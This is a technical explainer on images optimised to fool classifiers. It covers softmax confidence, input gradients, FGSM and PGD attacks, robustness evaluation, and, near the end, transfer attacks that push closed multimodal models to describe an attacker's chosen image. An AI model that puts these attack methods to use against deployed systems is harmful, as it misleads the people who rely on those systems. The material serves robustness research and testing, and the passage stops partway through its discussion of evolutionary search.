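# Optimised images that make classifiers confidently wrong, and what regularisation changes

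## What classifier confidence is and how an image is optimised to raise it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and picks the name of what it shows from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable constants, called weights, are set by training on labelled photographs. The network also gives a probability for the name it picks, called its confidence. On ordinary photographs, the name is often right and the confidence high. Since 2013, researchers have used optimisation to make pictures that raise the confidence close to 100% for a class no person would see in them. Some are photographs with changes too small to notice, and others look like television static. The same procedure can also produce a recognisable gorilla if it includes a constraint, called regularisation, that keeps the picture close to how natural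 images look. Researchers use such pictures to inspect what the network has learned. Regularisation greatly changes the resulting picture, but the classifier stays the same as long as its weights are fixed.

### From pixels to probabilities

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, which makes 784 numbers. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) used colour images of 227 by 227 pixels with three values per pixel, which makes 154,587 numbers. Its network was nearly identical to AlexNet, a 2012 design used in many of the early experiments, and was trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

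Roughly speaking, each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer has one output per class, or 1,000 in the AlexNet variant that *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes. Each output is a logit, a raw score for its class that can be any number, positive or negative.

A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the notation of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, S_c is the logit of class c and the probability is

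P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j),

where the sum runs over all the classes. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Take a classifier with only three classes and an image that gets logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities come out at 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The classifier names the top class, and its confidence is 66.5%.

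Now suppose another image gets logits of −8, −9 and −10. Every score is ten points lower. If a logit is evidence for its class, which is how *Feature Visualization* (2017) suggests reading it, then this image offers far less evidence for anything on the list. Softmax still returns 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, because subtracting the same amount from every logit divides the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Only the differences between logits count. (One can't simply look at the logits instead and distrust low ones, since ordinary training also works through softmax and so never teaches the network what the overall level should be.)

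Softmax always divides 100% of the probability among the known classes, whatever the picture, so it has no output for "none of these". The closest it can come is an even spread, which for ImageNet would be 0.1% per class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe a nearly even spread as the desirable output for a meaningless input, but the network produces one only if the logits happen to be almost equal. Yosinski and colleagues saw a mild form of the problem when they pointed a webcam at a person, with no ImageNet object in view. No class got a high probability, as one would hope. The researchers might have expected the probabilities to stay low and steady, but they fluctuated, often because of camera noise alone.

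Some other output layers give each class its own yes-or-no output, for example with the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + exp(−S_c)). Logits of −8, −9 and −10 then all become probabilities below 0.04%. The classifier can therefore reject every class at once, though this doesn't ensure that meaningless images will get low logits.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) explain in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that a classifier of this kind learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x, but not p(x), the probability that such an image would occur at all. A confidence of 99.99% therefore compares one known class with the other known classes and doesn't indicate whether the image resembles anything in the training set.

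### The input gradient

To train a network, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output and computes, for each weight, how fast the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Training then changes all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with other images.

To raise a class score by changing the image, we use the same calculation as in training, but keep the weights fixed at their trained values and adjust the pixels instead. Backpropagation continues past the first layer to the image itself and computes how fast the chosen score rises as each colour value of each pixel rises. Together, these rates form the input gradient, ∂S_c/∂x, which has the same shape as the image and points in the direction in which the score rises fastest.

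Simonyan and colleagues explain the input gradient using a linear approximation. Close to a given image, the logit is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, S_c(x) ≈ w·x + b, where the weights w are the input gradient at that image. Raising a pixel value by 0.1 adds about 0.05 to the logit if its gradient is 0.5, and lowering it by 0.1 adds the same amount if its gradient is −0.5. The contributions of all the pixels add together.

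The approximation only holds nearby, so the optimiser takes a small step, computes a fresh gradient and steps again:

x ← x + η ∂S_c/∂x.

Here η is the step size, which people choose by trial and error. The loop ends when the score reaches a target or after a set number of steps. It is not guaranteed to find the highest-scoring image, because the score has many local maxima and the starting image affects which one the procedure climbs towards.

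Computing the gradient requires access to the classifier's weights. Nguyen and colleagues showed that an evolutionary algorithm can optimise images without them, by mutating images at random and keeping those that score highest. This method uses only the classifier's outputs, but it usually needs far more tries.

### The general problem

Yosinski and colleagues write the task in a form that covers nearly everything in this field:

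x* = arg max over x of ( a_i(x) − R(x) ).

The term a_i(x) is the activation of unit i, which can be any single number the network computes from the image, such as a class logit. R(x) is a penalty that is large for unwanted images. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) named the method activation maximisation. The user has to choose a starting image, a score to raise and a regulariser R.

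**The starting image.** Erhan and colleagues started from random noise. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros, which represented the average training photograph because they subtracted that average from every input. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) gives noise and a photograph as the two usual options. Accounts differ on how much the start matters. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit and got roughly the same pattern from most of them, which surprised them, though their networks were small and their images no larger than MNIST digits. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a later survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), also reports that different random starts often lead to similar results. But the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the results of Yosinski and colleagues as heavily dependent on the initial image.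 Perhaps the kind of start matters more than which sample of noise is used. A run that starts from a photograph can reach a high score for another class while hardly changing the picture, and no run from noise will end at such an image.

**The score.** One can raise the activation of a unit deep inside the network, or a class logit, or the softmax probability. The last two sound interchangeable and aren't. In the three-class example, raising the first logit from 2 to 3 lifts the confidence from 66.5% to 84.4%. Leaving that logit at 2 and lowering the other two by one point each gives 84.4% as well. The gradient of the log-probability shows both routes at work:

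∂ log P_c/∂x = ∂S_c/∂x − Σ_j P_j ∂S_j/∂x.

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, this pushes the first logit up with a weight of 0.335 and the others down with weights of 0.245 and 0.090. An optimiser can therefore raise the probability by removing evidence for the other classes, without adding any more of the target class to the image.

Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit for this reason. They also tried the probability and found the pictures less distinct. *Feature Visualization* also reports better-looking images from logits, but gives this explanation only tentatively, alongside the possibility that softmax is simply hard to optimise through. However, the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues points out that an image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the logit for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike, and the target class may not even score highest. The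 logit is probably still the better choice for a clear picture of a class, but showing that a classifier can be confidently wrong requires a high probability. In their 2014 experiments with gradients, Nguyen and colleagues increased the softmax output until it reached 99.99%.

**The regulariser.** Setting R to zero leaves the pixels free. Simonyan and colleagues used R(x) = λ‖x‖², the sum of the squared pixel values times a constant λ, which discourages extreme values. Erhan and colleagues had no penalty term but rescaled the image after every step so that its overall size stayed the same. Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with an operation r, such as a slight blur, that acts on the image at each step:

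x ← r( x + η ∂a_i/∂x ).

This version is more general, because r doesn't have to correspond to the gradient of any penalty. All of these count as image regularisation.

The 2019 survey interprets the regulariser in terms of probability. If the score is log p(y|x) and R(x) is −log p(x), the quantity to maximise is log p(y|x) + log p(x), which equals log p(x, y). The best image is then one that belongs to the class and is also likely to occur. R supplies the p(x) that the classifier never learned. A model of which images are likely to occur, whether written by hand or trained on data, is called an image prior. The hand-written penalties above are very crude image priors.

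### How large a change is

When the starting point is a photograph, one needs a measure of how far the result has moved from it. Two measures dominate. The Euclidean norm, also written L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The max norm, written L∞, is the largest change to any single value. (*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) adds a third, L0, which counts how many values changed at all.)

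The max norm and the Euclidean norm can rank the same two changes to an image in opposite order. Suppose an MNIST digit has pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Flipping one pixel from black to white has a max norm of 1 and a Euclidean norm of 1. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.25 has a max norm of 0.25 and a Euclidean norm of 0.25 × √784, which is 7. The choice of norm therefore affects which of these changes a limit allows more readily.

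In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) measured their changes to images with the Euclidean norm. Goodfellow and colleagues used the max norm, arguing that ordinary digital images store each value in steps of 1/255 and discard anything finer, so a classifier shouldn't change its answer when every value moves by less than one step. Both norms only approximate what people can see.

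### Adversarial examples, fooling images and recognisable images

An adversarial example is a correctly classified image plus a small, optimised change that makes the classifier assign it to another class. In an example from the 2019 survey, a network labels a photograph of a school bus "ostrich" after a slight alteration, although a person still sees a bus.

The search for such an image fits the general problem. Szegedy and colleagues looked for an image x that gets the wrong label while the squared distance ‖x − x₀‖² from the original photograph x₀ stays small. R is this squared distance times a constant. Simonyan and colleagues used almost the same penalty, but measured the distance from the average training image rather than from one particular photograph. The adversarial example looks entirely natural and still gets the wrong label, so keeping an image close to natural images does not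 by itself make the classifier's answer correct.

A fooling image is one that people can't recognise but a classifier assigns to some class with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues call it a rubbish class example. The survey shows one made by applying unregularised gradient steps to random noise. The result is different noise, which a close relative of AlexNet classifies as "bell pepper".

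With a suitable regulariser, activation maximisation can instead produce an image whose class people recognise, such as the gorillas of Yosinski and colleagues. All three kinds of image can get high confidence, so somebody has to look at the picture to tell them apart. Even then the distinction isn't always clear, since Nguyen and colleagues found in 2014 that some of their evolved images became recognisable once a viewer knew the label. The terminology also varies. *Feature Visualization* uses "adversarial examples" for any image produced by unregularised optimisation, including those that started from noise and so never had a correct label.

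### Two meanings of regularisation

Weight regularisation, which long predates image regularisation, is a penalty on the classifier's parameters during training. The most common form, weight decay, adds λ‖θ‖² to the training error, where θ stands for all the weights, so that training favours small ones. Image regularisation in Simonyan's form subtracts λ‖x‖² from the score, where x is the image. Weight decay produces a different classifier because it acts during training, whereas the penalty on x acts after training and changes only the optimised image.

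Authors rarely say whether they mean regularising the network or the image. Goodfellow and colleagues mean the network, while Nguyen and colleagues mean the image when they report that regularisation makes their gradient-made pictures more recognisable. *Sensory Optimization* uses the unambiguous phrase "image regularization". *Feature Visualization* ranks its methods by how strongly they "regularize the model", although the model stays the same and only the image is constrained.

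A claim that regularisation gets rid of fooling images might mean that training produced a classifier for which such images are hard to find. It might instead mean that the penalty R steered the search away from them, in which case they still exist and score as high as before, and anyone can find them again by setting R to zero.

### The founding papers, 2009 to 2015

Activation maximisation began as a way to look inside networks. Erhan and colleagues published it in June 2009 and applied it to hidden units in networks that had learned without labels. In December 2013, Simonyan and colleagues used it on the class scores of an ImageNet classifier. In the same month, Szegedy and colleagues reported that imperceptible changes to a photograph could alter its label, and called the results adversarial examples. In December 2014, Nguyen and colleagues presented fooling images, and Goodfellow and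 colleagues argued that both adversarial examples and fooling images come from networks behaving too much like linear functions. Yosinski and colleagues brought these findings together in June 2015. They argued that optimising an image for a high activation tends to exploit "hacks", such as extreme pixel values and fine repeating patterns. These hacks also work on photographs, and blind search can find them too. Local linearity helps explain why there are so many. Many had concluded that a classifier could never guide a search from noise to a recognisable picture. Yosinski and colleagues thought the priors in earlier attempts might have been too weak, so they set out to build stronger regularisers.

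## Changing a photograph until the classifier names another class

A photograph already looks natural, so an optimiser that starts from one only has to change the label while keeping it that way. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Another method sets a limit on the change, called a budget, and searches for the worst mistake within it. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with a single step in 2014, and most tests now take many small steps.

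All three procedures use the loss, which is the training error on one image. For a label y, the loss is usually −log P_y, where P_y is the probability the classifier gives y. It is near zero when P_y is close to 1 and grows as P_y falls. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label, and the classifier may end up naming any other class. A targeted attack lowers the loss for one chosen wrong label. Both use the input gradient of the relevant loss to decide how to change the image.

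### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues started with a photograph x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label l. They looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean norm such that the classifier labels x + r as l and every pixel value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. This limit on the pixel values, called a box constraint, ensures that the result is a valid image.

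The requirement that the classifier must name l is awkward, because it is either true or false and gives the optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with the loss and minimised

c|r| + loss(x + r, l),

where |r| is the size of the change and c is a positive constant. Their optimiser was L-BFGS, which compares recent gradients to estimate how the slope itself is changing. This usually gives better steps than following the current gradient alone.

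The constant c sets the price of changing the image. If c is too large, r stays close to zero and the label doesn't change. If c is very small, the label changes easily but the image changes more than it has to. An outer search therefore tries several values of c and solves the whole problem again for each. (The paper describes looking for the smallest c that works, but one really wants the largest, since a higher price gives a smaller change.)

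The procedure would find the smallest change that works if the loss were convex, which roughly means shaped like a bowl with no separate dips. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the search may find a larger change than necessary. When it succeeds, we know that there is a misclassified image at least that close to the photograph, but there may be a closer one.

Szegedy and colleagues report that they found a tiny change that altered the classifier's answer for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, which is the square root of the average squared change. Over 64 examples for AlexNet, the distortion averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The altered photographs shown in the paper all got the label "ostrich".

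This kind of search is the right choice for finding how close the nearest mistake lies, because it doesn't require guessing a limit on the size of the change in advance. It takes a lot of computation, since each image needs many gradients for each value of c. Carlini and Wagner developed a more powerful attack along the same lines in 2016. According to *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), researchers commonly use it as a benchmark for new defences, and it fools some defended networks on which other attacks barely succeed.

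### One step along the sign of the gradient

Goodfellow and colleagues first set a limit, ε, on how much any pixel value could change, which bounds the max norm of the perturbation. They then aimed to raise the loss for the correct label as much as possible within that limit.

Under the linear approximation, the pixels' contributions to the loss simply add up, so the method can treat each pixel separately. A pixel with a positive gradient should go up by the full ε, and one with a negative gradient should go down by the full ε. The size of a pixel's gradient doesn't matter, only its sign:

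x′ = x + ε sign(∂J/∂x),

where J is the loss for the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method. For a targeted attack, one subtracts the sign of the gradient of the target label's loss instead.

The method needs only one run of backpropagation per image, so it suits quick first checks and producing examples in bulk. It always makes the largest change allowed, so it can't be used to find the smallest change that would have worked. Using ε = 0.007, it changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, gave to a photograph. That ε is about the smallest step in an 8-bit image after the network's rescaling.

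### A four-pixel example

The two approaches are easy to compare on a classifier small enough to work out by hand. Suppose an image has four pixels with values (0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and a logistic classifier has weights (1, −2, 3, −1) and no constant term. Its logit is

0.6 − 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.5.

The sigmoid function turns this into a probability of 38% that the object is present, so the classifier's answer is "absent".

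To raise the logit with a sign step of 0.1, we add 0.1 to the pixels with positive weights and subtract 0.1 from the others. The image becomes (0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3). The changes to the four pixels add 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to the logit, or 0.7 in total. This raises the logit to 0.2 and the probability to 55%, so the classifier now labels the image "present".

The smallest Euclidean change is different. It goes straight towards the decision boundary, where the logit is zero, and so it follows the weights themselves rather than their signs. Its length is the distance the logit has to rise divided by the Euclidean norm of the weights:

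0.5 / √(1 + 4 + 9 + 1) = 0.5 / √15 = 0.129.

The pixels change by about (0.033, −0.067, 0.100, −0.033), with most of the change in the pixel that has the largest weight. The sign step is longer, with a Euclidean norm of 0.2, but the largest change to any single pixel is 0.1 in both cases. The shorter change only just reaches the boundary, and no change with a smaller Euclidean norm would reach it. The sign step gets well past the boundary, as far as any change limited to 0.1 per pixel can.

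Random changes do much worse. There are 16 ways to move each of the four pixels up or down by 0.1. Only one raises the logit above zero, and two more put it exactly on the boundary. With hundreds of pixels, the individual changes largely cancel out in nearly all random patterns, because each is as likely to lower the logit as to raise it.

For a logistic classifier, the sign step is exactly the most damaging change within the budget, because the gradient is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A person looking at the pattern of changes wouldn't connect it with 3s and 7s.

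### Repeated steps inside a budget

In a deep network, the linear approximation only holds close to the photograph, so one large step may not change the predicted class. The obvious remedy is to return to the usual loop of small steps, keeping the total change within the budget.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard test. The update is

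x ← Π( x + α sign(∂J/∂x) ),

where α is the step size and Π is a projection, which moves the image back to the nearest point inside the budget. With a max-norm budget, this just means resetting any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. In the four-pixel example with steps of 0.04, the pixels would have moved by 0.04, 0.08 and then 0.12, and the projection cuts the last figure to 0.1. The result is the same as that of the single sign step, because the gradient of a logistic classifier never changes direction. In a deep network, the later steps can correct the earlier ones.

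The method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD, although it increases the loss for the correct label. Mądry and colleagues started it from a random point within the budget rather than from the photograph, so that several runs on the same photograph follow different paths. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their budget was 8 of the 255 brightness levels, and they took 7 or 20 steps of 2 levels each.

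To check whether the attack could have found a much worse mistake, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five example images. The runs ended far apart but reached very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. The results are encouraging but don't prove this, and they accept that there could be isolated images with much higher losses that such methods wouldn't find.

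Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the sensible default for testing a classifier against image changes up to a stated size. It requires one gradient computation per step in each restart. It doesn't find the smallest change that alters the predicted class, but repeating it with smaller and smaller size limits gives an estimate.

### What the first experiments found

Szegedy and colleagues measured their MNIST attacks on several small networks. Two of these, each with two hidden layers, classified every training digit correctly and misclassified about 1.6% of new ones. Average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 reduced their accuracy on the training digits to 0%. Both distortions correspond to a change with a Euclidean norm somewhat less than 2.

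These changes are unusual compared with random noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than either distortion, caused no errors on the same two networks. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the networks misclassified 5% and 4.3% of the digits. At 1, the digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

The experiments also included three linear classifiers that differed only in their weight decay. The average distortion needed to cause a misclassification was 0.062 with the weakest decay and 0.14 with the strongest, but the error rate on ordinary test digits rose from 7.4% to 20%. Stronger weight regularisation therefore made the classifier harder to fool but did not eliminate the mistakes.

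Goodfellow and colleagues used a larger change on MNIST, shifting every pixel by 0.25. They justified this by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the altered digits. A shallow softmax classifier got 99.9% of these digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper maxout network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, they used an ε of 0.1 on preprocessed pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5. A convolutional maxout network got 87.15% of those images wrong, giving the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The smallest-change search can stop as soon as the label changes, but the sign step often went well past that point.

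Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples exploit only accidents of one network's training, in which case they should be harmless to another network. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half, with different layer sizes, and network C on the second half, with the same layer sizes as A. Then they altered test digits until A got all of them wrong, and gave the same digits to B and C. The table shows the error rates, with random noise for comparison.

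| Change to the test digits | A | B (other layer sizes) | C (other training images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised against A, distortion 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Optimised against A, amplified to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the original size, the changes transfer weakly to C. C misclassifies 2.1% of unaltered test digits and 2.4% of digits with added noise, so the optimised changes account for only about 3.5 points of its 5.9% error rate on the optimised images. When Szegedy and colleagues amplified each change to 0.1 while keeping its direction, C's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size still had almost no effect. This is probably because a search for the smallest change stops just past A's decision boundary, and C's boundary lies a little further in the same direction. An image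 is therefore more likely to transfer if the search uses the whole budget instead of stopping at the first success.

Differences in the size of the change to the image can also make comparisons between models misleading. Examples made against the linear classifier with the strongest weight decay fooled the two small networks 48.1% and 47% of the time, while examples made against each of these networks fooled the other only 6.6% and 20.3% of the time. But the changes made against the linear classifier were more than twice as large, so the higher rates don't show that linear classifiers produce more transferable examples.

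Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds, and averaged their predictions. Sign steps against the whole group gave an error rate of 91.1%, and steps against just one member still gave 87.9%. The attack transferred strongly between networks, so averaging offered very little protection.

### Judging whether an attack has worked

The simplest measure of an attack's success is whether the label changed. Only images that the classifier originally got right should count, because otherwise its ordinary mistakes would look like successful attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the attack success rate as the share of initially correct images that become wrong. It also matters which label, if any, the attack aims for. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can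 succeed by changing the label from one breed of dog to a very similar one, whereas an attack that turns a school bus into an ostrich must change the label to an unrelated class.

Confidence and error rate are separate results. The four-pixel image was misclassified with only 55% confidence. In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST results, the shallow classifier was wrong more often than the maxout network but less confident when it was wrong. Confidence on individual images can also differ widely from the average, so someone who needs a specific image above 99% has to check that image.

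A claim about the size of a change to an image needs to state the norm, the budget and the pixel scale. An ε of 0.1 in preprocessed values isn't the same as 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Very large budgets make the exercise meaningless, since the altered image no longer shows what the photograph showed. Mądry and colleagues noticed a paper that reported 70% accuracy with a max-norm budget of 0.7. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can get 70% right on that. The attack in the paper must have been too weak to find this easy solution.

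The natural control is random noise of the same size as the optimised change. If the noise does nearly as much damage, the classifier is just fragile and the optimisation has added little. The results in the table above pass this test easily when the change is 0.1, but network C only just passes at the smaller size.

A failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. Anyone can check a wrongly labelled image that falls within the budget, but when an attack finds none, there may be no such image or the attack may have been poor. Mądry and colleagues tested an undefended MNIST network whose accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% after a single sign step, so a weak attack was enough to show that it was vulnerable. On a network they had trained to resist attacks, accuracy was 95.6% after one step, 93.2% after 40 steps, and 89.3% after 100 steps with 20 restarts. The strongest attack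 found more than twice as many errors as the single step. On their defended CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% after one step and 45.8% after 20. They conclude that tests with the one-step method alone aren't fully reliable.

*Evasion Attacks* (2026) suggests that the gap between the two methods depends on the budget. With a budget of 0.02, 20 steps of PGD reduced the accuracy of an undefended MNIST classifier only from 98.63% to 97.58%, and one step gave nearly the same result. At 0.15, PGD reduced accuracy to 32.47%, and it did more damage than the single step at most budgets. Rounding the pixel values of the same altered images to fewer levels raised accuracy to 46.56%. However, PGD had optimised those images against the classifier without rounding, so a fair test of rounding as a defence would have to optimise them again with the rounding included.

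The same issue comes up with defences that involve chance. *PDA* (2026), for example, randomly rewords a question about an image and splits it into parts to protect the model that answers it. The paper acknowledges that ordinary PGD, which computes its gradient from a single random version of the question, may be mismatched to such a defence. Its tests therefore include budgets up to 8/255 and adaptive attacks, which account for the randomness. Such an attack could, for example, average the gradient over many random versions.

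To avoid arguments over settings, many researchers now use AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks with no parameters to tune. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, describes it as a widely accepted standard and lists the customary max-norm budgets, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The attack is used to measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. Papers usually report this alongside clean accuracy, the share it gets right on unaltered images.

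Thorough testing is slow. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, report that AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on a modern graphics processor for one large model and 1,000 images. The one-step method processed ten images on each of 14 models in under 20 seconds. But it agreed with the stronger attacks on only 48% of model pairs, about what chance would give, when Wang and colleagues used such small samples of unlabelled photographs to rank models by robustness. They also treat PGD and AutoAttack as references rather than as the truth about robustness, which seems right, since an untried attack might succeed where both fail.

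### How current models fare

Undefended image classifiers are still about as easy to fool as they were in 2013. Wang and colleagues ran 50 steps of PGD at 8/255 on images that each model had classified correctly. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, then got 0% of them right, as did CLIP ViT-L/14, a larger network trained on captioned photographs. In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026), five programs that distinguish real photographs from generated ones did no better against PGD with the same budget.

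LLaVA, which connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model and answers questions in words, still gave the right answer in 57.6% of the cases that Wang and colleagues attacked, even with an undefended encoder. CLIP scored 0%, but the gap is not good evidence that LLaVA is much more robust, because the task was different and a model can guess the answers to some questions without seeing the picture clearly. A single run of 50 steps may also be a weaker test for such a system than for a plain classifier.

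*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reports that untargeted PGD reduced the performance of both open models it tested. As the attack budget grew, the accuracy of one of them, Llama 3.2 Vision, dropped sharply and then levelled off at a loss of about 10 percentage points. The paper tentatively attributes this plateau to the model's architecture and training. Alternatively, the attack may have stopped making progress, since a larger budget should let a competent attacker find more damaging changes to the image.

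Larger models and more training data do help against changes that nobody has optimised. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 vision models on distortions such as coloured geometric masks, artistic renditions and ordinary image corruption, all made without gradients and often plainly visible. The best model, DINOv2-G, was fooled on only 10.3% of the images it had classified correctly. On average, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the attack success rate by about 13 points, and a tenfold increase in training data lowered it by about 3. Models trained by contrastive learning, the group that includes CLIP, had an average rate of 27.9%. Under PGD, by contrast, CLIP ViT-L/14 failed 100% of the time, so a model that copes fairly well with a mask covering much of the picture can still have no defence against a faint pattern computed from its own gradient.

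Companies keep the weights of most commercial models private, so attackers optimise an image against open models and hope that it transfers. Typically, they alter one photograph to make the closed model describe a different photograph of their choice. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the new attack succeeded 55.7% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the better of the two earlier attacks in the comparison. Tests using only the earlier attacks would have made Luna look much more robust than it is. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) finds that small GPT-5 models resist transferred attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models, but that result may also depend on the attacks used.

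The success rate also depends heavily on how closely the description has to match the target. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes results at a strict similarity threshold of 0.9, where its best attack succeeded between 3.3% and 15.0% of the time on models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini families. On Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate was 12.1% but the average similarity was 0.61, so many of the failed attacks may still have shifted the description partway towards the target.

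## Synthesising an image for a chosen class without regularisation

An optimiser that starts from noise or a blank canvas can set every pixel to any value a screen can display, whereas an attack on a photograph has to leave the picture looking almost the same. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues tried three ways of generating images from such starting points for classes chosen in advance. They hoped for recognisable pictures, but most of the images were static or abstract patterns, and classifiers assigned many of them to the chosen class with over 99% confidence.

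### Following the gradient from a blank image

The simplest method is to follow the input gradient with no penalty and no budget. For the four-pixel classifier from the previous section, with weights (1, −2, 3, −1), the gradient of the logit equals the weights, so a step size of 0.1 changes the pixels by (0.1, −0.2, 0.3, −0.1). All four pixels start at 0.5, a mid-grey, and any pixel that would leave the range from 0 to 1 is set to the nearer limit.

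| Step | Pixels | Logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 | 88.1% |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.1, 1, 0.3) | 3.2 | 96.1% |
| 3 | (0.8, 0, 1, 0.2) | 3.6 | 97.3% |
| 5 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4.0 | 98.2% |

Every pixel ends up either black or white. No valid image scores higher, and every other starting image leads to the same result, because this classifier's gradient never changes. Without the limits on the pixels, the logit would keep rising by 1.5 per step. The final image shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes, since the first and third pixels both end up white although the third has three times the weight.

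In a deep network, the gradient changes during the ascent, and people tend to stop once the classifier reaches a chosen confidence, which may happen before many of the pixels hit their limits. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet photograph, added a little Gaussian noise (standard deviation 1/255) and raised the softmax probability of one class until it reached 99.99%. They describe the resulting images as mostly unrecognisable, but they show examples for only 20 classes, so this experiment doesn't give a success rate across all 1,000.

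Images made this way typically look like fine, grainy noise, sometimes with blurry traces of the class. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, attribute the noise to the gradient, which often has large high-frequency components. This means it tends to push neighbouring pixels in different directions, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar.

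### Raising the logit or the probability

In the four-pixel example, raising the logit is equivalent to raising the probability because the probability depends only on that logit. With competing classes, the two goals can produce different images. Suppose the classifier has a second class with weights (0, 0, 4, 0), and softmax converts the two logits into probabilities.

Raising the first logit still leads to (1, 0, 1, 0), where both logits are 4 and the confidence in the first class is only 50%. Raising the first class's probability requires raising the first logit minus the second, which has the gradient (1, −2, −1, −1). This ascent ends at (1, 0, 0, 0), with logits of 1 and 0 and a confidence of 73.1%. The third pixel is now black because, although making it white raises the first logit more than any other pixel does, it raises the second logit even more.

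Zhu and Cangelosi avoid this by raising the logit, because they want to see what the chosen unit responds to, whereas Nguyen and colleagues needed a high probability.

Gradient ascent on the probability P_c can start slowly, because the gradient of P_c is P_c times the gradient of log P_c. If 1,000 classes start out with equal probabilities, P_c is 0.001 and the first steps are tiny. Maximising log P_c instead avoids the slow start, and the same image maximises both because the logarithm rises whenever the probability does.

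### Evolution with one gene per pixel

To search without gradients, Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which stores the best image found so far for each class. At each step, it picks a stored image, mutates it and runs the classifier on the result. If the classifier gives the new image higher confidence for any class than it gave that class's stored image, the new image replaces the stored one. An image evolved for one kind of lizard can therefore become the stored image for another.

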